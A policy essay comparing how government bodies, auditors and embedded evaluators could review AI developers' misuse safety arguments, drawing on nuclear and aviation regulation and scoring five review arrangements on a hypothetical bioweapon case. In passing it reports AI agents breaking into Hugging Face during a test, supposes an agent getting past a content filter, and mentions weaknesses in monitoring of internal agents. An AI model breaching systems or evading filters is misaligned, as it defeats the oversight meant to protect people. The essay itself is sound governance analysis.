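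The project supports one part of an argument about misuse risk, the claim that a safeguard works. It gives the NNSA no power over whether Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but those developers can choose whether to use it.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission power over developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to developers of the most capable models, who must test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

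The Commission's AI Office can require documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's software interface, or for access to the source code. AISI and CAISI can ask for the same things, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses its requests.

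The Commission does not approve models before release. It can ask a developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious concerns, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code and information that affects national security. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers send the AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models. When they need to publish something, it can be a summary that omits details whose release would weaken their safeguards. This lets the regulator see more than the public, much as an NRC inspector sees more of a plant's security plan than the plant's neighbours do.

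The Commission has less direct access to information about attackers. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, which also run the intelligence services. The AI Office could insist on seeing how a developer estimated the number of people who might try to build a biological weapon, but it would need help from national governments to judge whether the estimate was realistic.

### Audit laws and voluntary audits

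California and Illinois have gone further than the federal government in making developers accept outside scrutiny. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Developers can redact details to protect public safety or national security, but they normally have to describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The NRC's commissioners similarly required a legal reason for each deletion in the Diablo Canyon case.

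Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. California's process addresses the problem that anyone can claim to be an expert on AI safety. But a state can't give an auditor a federal security clearance, so even a well-qualified auditor may have to judge a misuse argument without the government's information about attackers.

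On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should, under the accord, have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own.

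The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. That is useful, but a filter can work as designed and still miss attacks its designers did not expect. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. It sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and no government agency supervises it.

The accord leaves room for these steps to become law "over time". Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same ideas, such as independent evaluation. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise competition concerns.

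In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside a developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model throughout its development instead of receiving a finished report. This might partly answer the complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on the release decision.

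Embedded evaluators' effectiveness depends on the terms of their arrangement with the company, just as METR depended on OpenAI for records of the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but can't see the monitoring records, or can't publish a disagreement, may not learn or reveal much more than an ordinary contractor.

### Plans announced since October

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will examine how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other failures.

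The group has 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The group will also recommend what role the federal government should play. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group's charter includes finding ways to improve the government's response using existing powers. Clayton's position should make it easier to bring in intelligence about attackers, though Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. Nobody has announced that the group will test models or decide on releases.

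Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to give the NSA more power, and the House sent it to two committees. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them and before deploying a substantially changed version. Reviewers would check whether the models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

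The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. This rule would prevent the kind of delay that held up the public version of the spent fuel study, but an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. Gottheimer also argued that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace a government review.

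### Powers and access compared

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Classified threat information | What it publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government policy | Voluntary | Through security agencies | Research, methods and some results | No |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary | Works with the NSA, but the extent is unclear | Guidance, but no longer model reports | No |
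| NSA-led testing | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Yes | No duty to publish | No |
| NNSA, with Anthropic | Its nuclear responsibilities and a voluntary partnership | Voluntary | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Anthropic published the test results | No |
| European Commission | AI Act | Can require it | Depends on member states | Must protect confidential details | Not in advance, but it can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
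| Auditors under state laws | Illinois and California law | Through the audit | No clearance from the state | Depends on the law | The laws concern audits, not licences |
| Auditors under the accord | Voluntary commitment | Whatever the company gives | No right to it | Reports go to a board committee | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on their clearances | Depends on the company's terms | No legal power |
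| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | No testing role announced | Led by the intelligence director | Report due by about February 2027 | No power announced |

The NNSA and the NSA have the best access to secrets about weapons and hacking, but each looks at only part of a developer's argument about misuse risk. The Commission can ask about the whole argument but has to get information about attackers from others. No American body has the job of checking that a developer's claims about its model, its safeguards and its likely attackers are consistent with each other.

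### Who looks at misuse and accidents together?

AISI and the European Commission both deal with deliberate misuse and with systems that escape human control. The AI Act's duties cover serious risks from both, so one office can compare a developer's misuse safeguards with its plans for containing its own agents. But the case of the borrowed identity card in Japan showed that an office may have both kinds of information and still not compare them.

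The NNSA project deals only with misuse. The NSA's classified test is harder to classify, because a model that can break into a company for a criminal can also do so by accident, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The same measurement of hacking ability could therefore inform reviews of both misuse and accidents. But a model may need a filter to stop criminals and an isolated network to contain its own agents, and a hacking score does not measure whether either works.

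CAISSI works in both areas. After helping to build the chemistry test, it joined the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for dealing with accidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes advice on watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices usefully adapt methods that security teams use against human hackers.

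Less information seems to pass in the other direction, from accidents to misuse reviews. If an agent finds a way around a content filter during a company's test, the company might record this as an accident. But a criminal could use the same method, so anyone reviewing the misuse argument needs to know about it. Under the American practices, notifying the government is voluntary, and a warning that reaches one agency may not reach the people testing the same model at another. The British and American institutes have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which gives them a way to share such findings. An auditor working under the White House accord would depend on the company to mention them.

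## Which way of reviewing AI misuse arguments does the evidence favour?

Governments could close the gaps between these bodies in at least five ways:

1. One authority reviews both accidents and misuse.
2. Two authorities divide the work, and the law makes each consult the other.
3. A civilian safety body decides, after a panel of cleared reviewers has examined the evidence.
4. A security agency takes the lead.
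5. Private auditors do the reviews under public supervision.

The first two options are familiar from nuclear power. The IAEA's advisers lean towards the first, while its safety panel considered consultation essential wherever there are two regulators. The main proposals for AI focus more on whether reviewers should work for the government or for private firms.

### Public or private reviewers?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine existing audit systems, nearly all of them American. The systems included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. For each one, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

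Researchers found that governments do more of the reviewing themselves when an accident or attack could badly harm outsiders, when the risks are poorly understood, when a firm's claims are expensive to check, and when the evidence is sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout the process. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

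A biological misuse argument meets all four conditions. For critical risks of this kind, Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts they appoint, to run the tests that need deep access to a model. These reviewers would need security clearances. Private auditors could check a company's governance, most of its security and its results on standard question sets. This division of work is close to the third arrangement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats this advice.

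The study's rough estimate is that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. Scaled to the size of the AI industry, aviation's staffing levels would mean 600 to 900 people, and nuclear cybersecurity's would mean 1,250 to 2,000. CAISSI could not come close to affording either, since its whole budget of $10 million would pay even 300 people only about $33,000 each.

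The study describes who audits what but does not measure whether the audits work. Governments may keep sensitive reviews to themselves because they do the reviews better, or only because they don't want to share secrets.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, came closer to addressing what works. It compared security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It focused mainly on how developers protect their own systems from theft and tampering, so only part of it applies to what users can get a model to do.

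The clearest lesson from the evidence is that regulators shouldn't take a company's word about its own safeguards. The American health department at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department found similar problems among contractors who had vouched for their own cybersecurity.

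Outside checks can fail too. Some tools that scan payment systems missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates despite serious flaws. The health department lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches increased.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. The institute could inspect developers, suspend their work and impose fines starting at $10 million for the worst violations. Specialists from the NSA or CISA would do some of the testing by attacking developers' systems, and would report the results to the institute, a civilian body that would make the decisions.

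The other three options are approval for government use, certification by an industry group, and voluntary cooperation. The researchers expected the strictest option to give the most security and burden companies the most. They had too little data to say which industry's rules had produced the best security, so they did not call the strictest option the best.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for private auditors. They don't want companies to check themselves, but they also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous if the company manages it badly.

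A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards, as it does for the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

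*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how embedded evaluators could work, with access similar to an employee's. In a March 2026 trial, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The proposal mainly concerns companies' internal use of AI, but reviewers of a misuse argument would need much the same access to records and staff.

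The case for putting a security agency in charge comes from politicians. Representative Gottheimer, whose bill would give the NSA this role, argues that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity. Stein and colleagues partly agree about clearances, but would grant the clearances to a public safety body and its appointed experts.

### Reporting incidents that undermine the argument

Reviewers also have to learn when the argument stops being true. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a rule for this, based on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

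Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to the most serious threats. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that case. The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate the emergency response. Afterwards, the agency could investigate, with access to records and the model, and order every relevant developer to fix the problem.

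Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of a developer that discovers someone using its system to help make a biological weapon. The agency would bring together specialists in AI, bioweapons and pandemics. It might later order developers to improve the filters that detect jailbreaks.

The definition includes near misses, as nuclear rules do. Ortega cites a plant that had to report an eight-hour outage of a containment system, although there was no accident. His rule might also have helped with the borrowed identity card in Japan. The security staff there had to decide whether the incident was serious, which is harder than deciding whether it contradicted a written claim that only the right person could use a card.

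Companies could avoid reports by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that, before release, the agency check that each case includes broad claims, such as that there is no unacceptable cyber risk. He does not say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

The proposal covers only systems that developers have released to the public, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use too.

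He also cites the FAA's reinforced cockpit doors as an example of a regulator learning from an attack. But the Germanwings crash showed that such a fix can create a new danger, so an agency that can order one across the whole industry should check its side effects, especially if the agency has to act quickly.

Ortega does not say which agency should run the system, so a government could add his rule to any of the five arrangements.

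### One biological argument, five reviews

Suppose a developer wants to release an assistant that could help people make a biological weapon if its filter failed. The developer expects five attempts a year, all by novices. It estimates that with the filter working, the assistant raises each novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The added risk is:

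5 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 50 expected deaths a year

The limit is 100, so the assistant passes. But four people know or suspect something that the argument leaves out:

- An intelligence analyst knows about a group with a trained microbiologist. The assistant would raise this group's chance of success by one percentage point, so a single attempt each year would add 100 expected deaths and bring the total to 150.
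- An engineer at the company has recorded an accident in which an AI agent got past the filter during an internal test.
- A hospital doctor knows that a stricter filter would refuse urgent questions from her laboratory. The stricter filter would halve the risk to 75, which is below the limit.
- An epidemiologist with no access to the review thinks an attack could kill far more than 10,000 people.

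Each could lead to a kind of failure that has already happened in nuclear power or aviation. Perhaps nobody will check the conflict between the filter and the hospital. The engineer's warning might not reach the people reviewing misuse. Officials might impose the stricter filter because of the analyst's evidence without telling anyone what they gave up for it. The epidemiologist might be unable to challenge the result.

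In the table, 2 means somebody has the duty and the means to prevent the failure, 1 means somebody could prevent it but may not, and 0 means nobody is well placed to prevent it. The scores are judgements based on how similar arrangements have worked.

| Arrangement | Conflict nobody checks | Warning not passed on | Trade made in secret | Conclusion outsiders cannot challenge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
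| One authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Two authorities that must consult | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Civilian body with cleared panel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Security agency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Private auditors under supervision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A single authority could ask hospitals about the stricter filter, but nobody would require it to (1). The engineer's report might stay with the accident staff, just as news of the identity card stayed with the security staff in Japan, though the head of the authority could order the accident staff to share it (1). If the authority imposed the stricter filter, it might publish the cost to hospitals and keep the threat secret, as the FAA did when it removed oxygen from lavatories (1). The epidemiologist could send in her estimate, but like the objectors at Diablo Canyon, she might never find out whether the staff had already considered it (0).

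With **two authorities**, a security authority reviews misuse, and a safety authority deals with accidents and harm to ordinary users. The security authority would have to consult the safety authority before requiring the stricter filter, and the safety authority would probably raise the effect on hospitals. But the security authority could ignore the advice or ask too late, as the Pentagon reportedly did near El Paso (1). The engineer's accident would go to the safety authority, which might have no decision to make and so no reason to consult anyone (0). Officials in both authorities would know about the trade-off, but the public might not (1). The safety authority could publish its own estimate of the deaths, which the epidemiologist could then dispute (1).

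**A civilian body with a cleared panel** would have a doctor on the panel, along with specialists in biology, AI security and intelligence. The panel would check that all the developer's claims fit together, so it would have to ask how the stricter filter would affect hospitals (2). It could request accident records, but it might not know that the engineer's report existed (1). People outside the government would see both sides of the trade-off before the decision and could publish a dissent that left out the secrets (2). The epidemiologist could present her estimate at an open meeting, as members of the public did during the spent fuel study, but she still couldn't read the evidence (1).

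A **security agency** would look for ways to misuse the assistant and would have little reason to ask about hospitals (0). It would already have the analyst's information but would still depend on the company for the engineer's report (1). It could insist on the stricter filter without explaining why to anyone outside (0), and the epidemiologist might not know a review had taken place (0).

A private auditor with a wide remit might find the refused hospital questions in the company's records, but a narrower audit could miss them (1). An auditor working inside the company might also find the engineer's report, but wouldn't hear about the microbiologist without a clearance (1). The auditor could publish how often the filter refuses legitimate questions, but couldn't judge whether a secret threat justified the refusals (1). The epidemiologist could complain to the supervising body if the auditor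 ignored her. A detailed public report would also help her, but its detail would depend on what the auditor was allowed to publish (1).

The civilian body with a panel scores at least as well as every other arrangement in every column, so no weighting of the failures would put another arrangement ahead of it.

The panel's lead depends on its access to information. If the developer withheld its refusal records and the intelligence services withheld information about the threat, both of the panel's scores of 2 would fall to 1, and its total would be 4, the same as for private auditors. This could easily happen, since the 2004 committee on spent fuel never received the design basis threat.

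Ortega's rule would help with warnings, where the panel scores only 1. If the rule covered internal tests, the developer would have to report the engineer's accident within 24 hours, because it weakened the claim that the filter works. The civilian body could then send the report to the panel. It would also need the power to delay a release, which AISI and CAISSI lack.

Private auditors could do the routine checks, as Stein and colleagues suggest, and leave the panel to concentrate on attackers and dangerous capabilities. The record from nuclear power and aviation favours this combination over any of the five arrangements alone. But the record is mostly individual failures, and nobody has yet tried the combination on AI.

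### Objections to these arrangements

A security agency may want the abilities it is reviewing. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it could have a use for a model that is good at hacking. It might be reluctant to delay the model, or keep quiet about a weakness it hoped to exploit. The agency could be allowed to test models but not to decide on their release, as in the strictest RAND option. This removes much of the conflict of interest, but the civilian body still couldn't be sure that the testers had reported everything, so it could have a second team repeat some of the tests.

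Civilian reviewers, by contrast, may know too little about attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every common method of testing for misuse contains assumptions about the attacker. If a developer tests whether novices can make a weapon, the result is little guide to what a trained microbiologist could do. Clearances would let the panel question those assumptions, and the government could give the panel an official description of the attacker, as it does for nuclear plants.

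If intelligence services still refuse to share their best information, they could check the panel's assumptions themselves and tell it which ones are too optimistic. The NNSA did something similar when it corrected Anthropic's classifier without revealing weapons secrets.

Stein and colleagues warn that private auditors may be lenient with the companies that choose them, in the hope of being chosen again. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They also want other ways of paying auditors. The simplest might be for the supervising body to choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to.

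Even auditors who don't depend on a client's money can't be fully independent if the client controls their access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The law would have to guarantee auditors access and protect those who act in good faith.

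Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. A company might say that publishing how often its filter fails would help attackers, when it is really worried about how customers will react. Charnock and colleagues would let companies remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing passages affect the conclusions. That would make it harder to hide a bad result, though the company and the evaluator may disagree about what is sensitive. The NRC's long review of the spent fuel study shows why a third party should settle such disputes by a fixed date.

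The comparison with nuclear power and aviation may be misleading. A reactor has one main purpose, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, study diseases and plan lessons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that AI has far lower barriers to entry and spreads much faster, because anyone can copy a model cheaply once its developer releases it. A regulator can inspect every nuclear plant in a country but not every computer that runs a copied model, and none of the five arrangements solves that problem.

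*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) responds to such criticism by arguing that the comparison still warns us about what won't work for AI. The failures in the table support this argument. They happened because one group did not tell another what it knew, or because nobody was required to ask, and they had little to do with nuclear or aviation technology. AI companies and their regulators can make the same mistakes, as the accidents of 2026 showed.

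The difference in speed is more serious. The spent fuel committee took about six months to write its classified report. If a developer released a major new model every two months, a panel working at that pace would finish reviewing one model only after the developer had released three more.

The panel would therefore have to approve an argument together with the conditions under which it holds, such as a limit on how often testers can get past the filter. Auditors could check those conditions continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Under that rule, a new model that exceeded the limit would lose its approval, and the developer would have to withdraw it or restrict access until the panel had completed another review.
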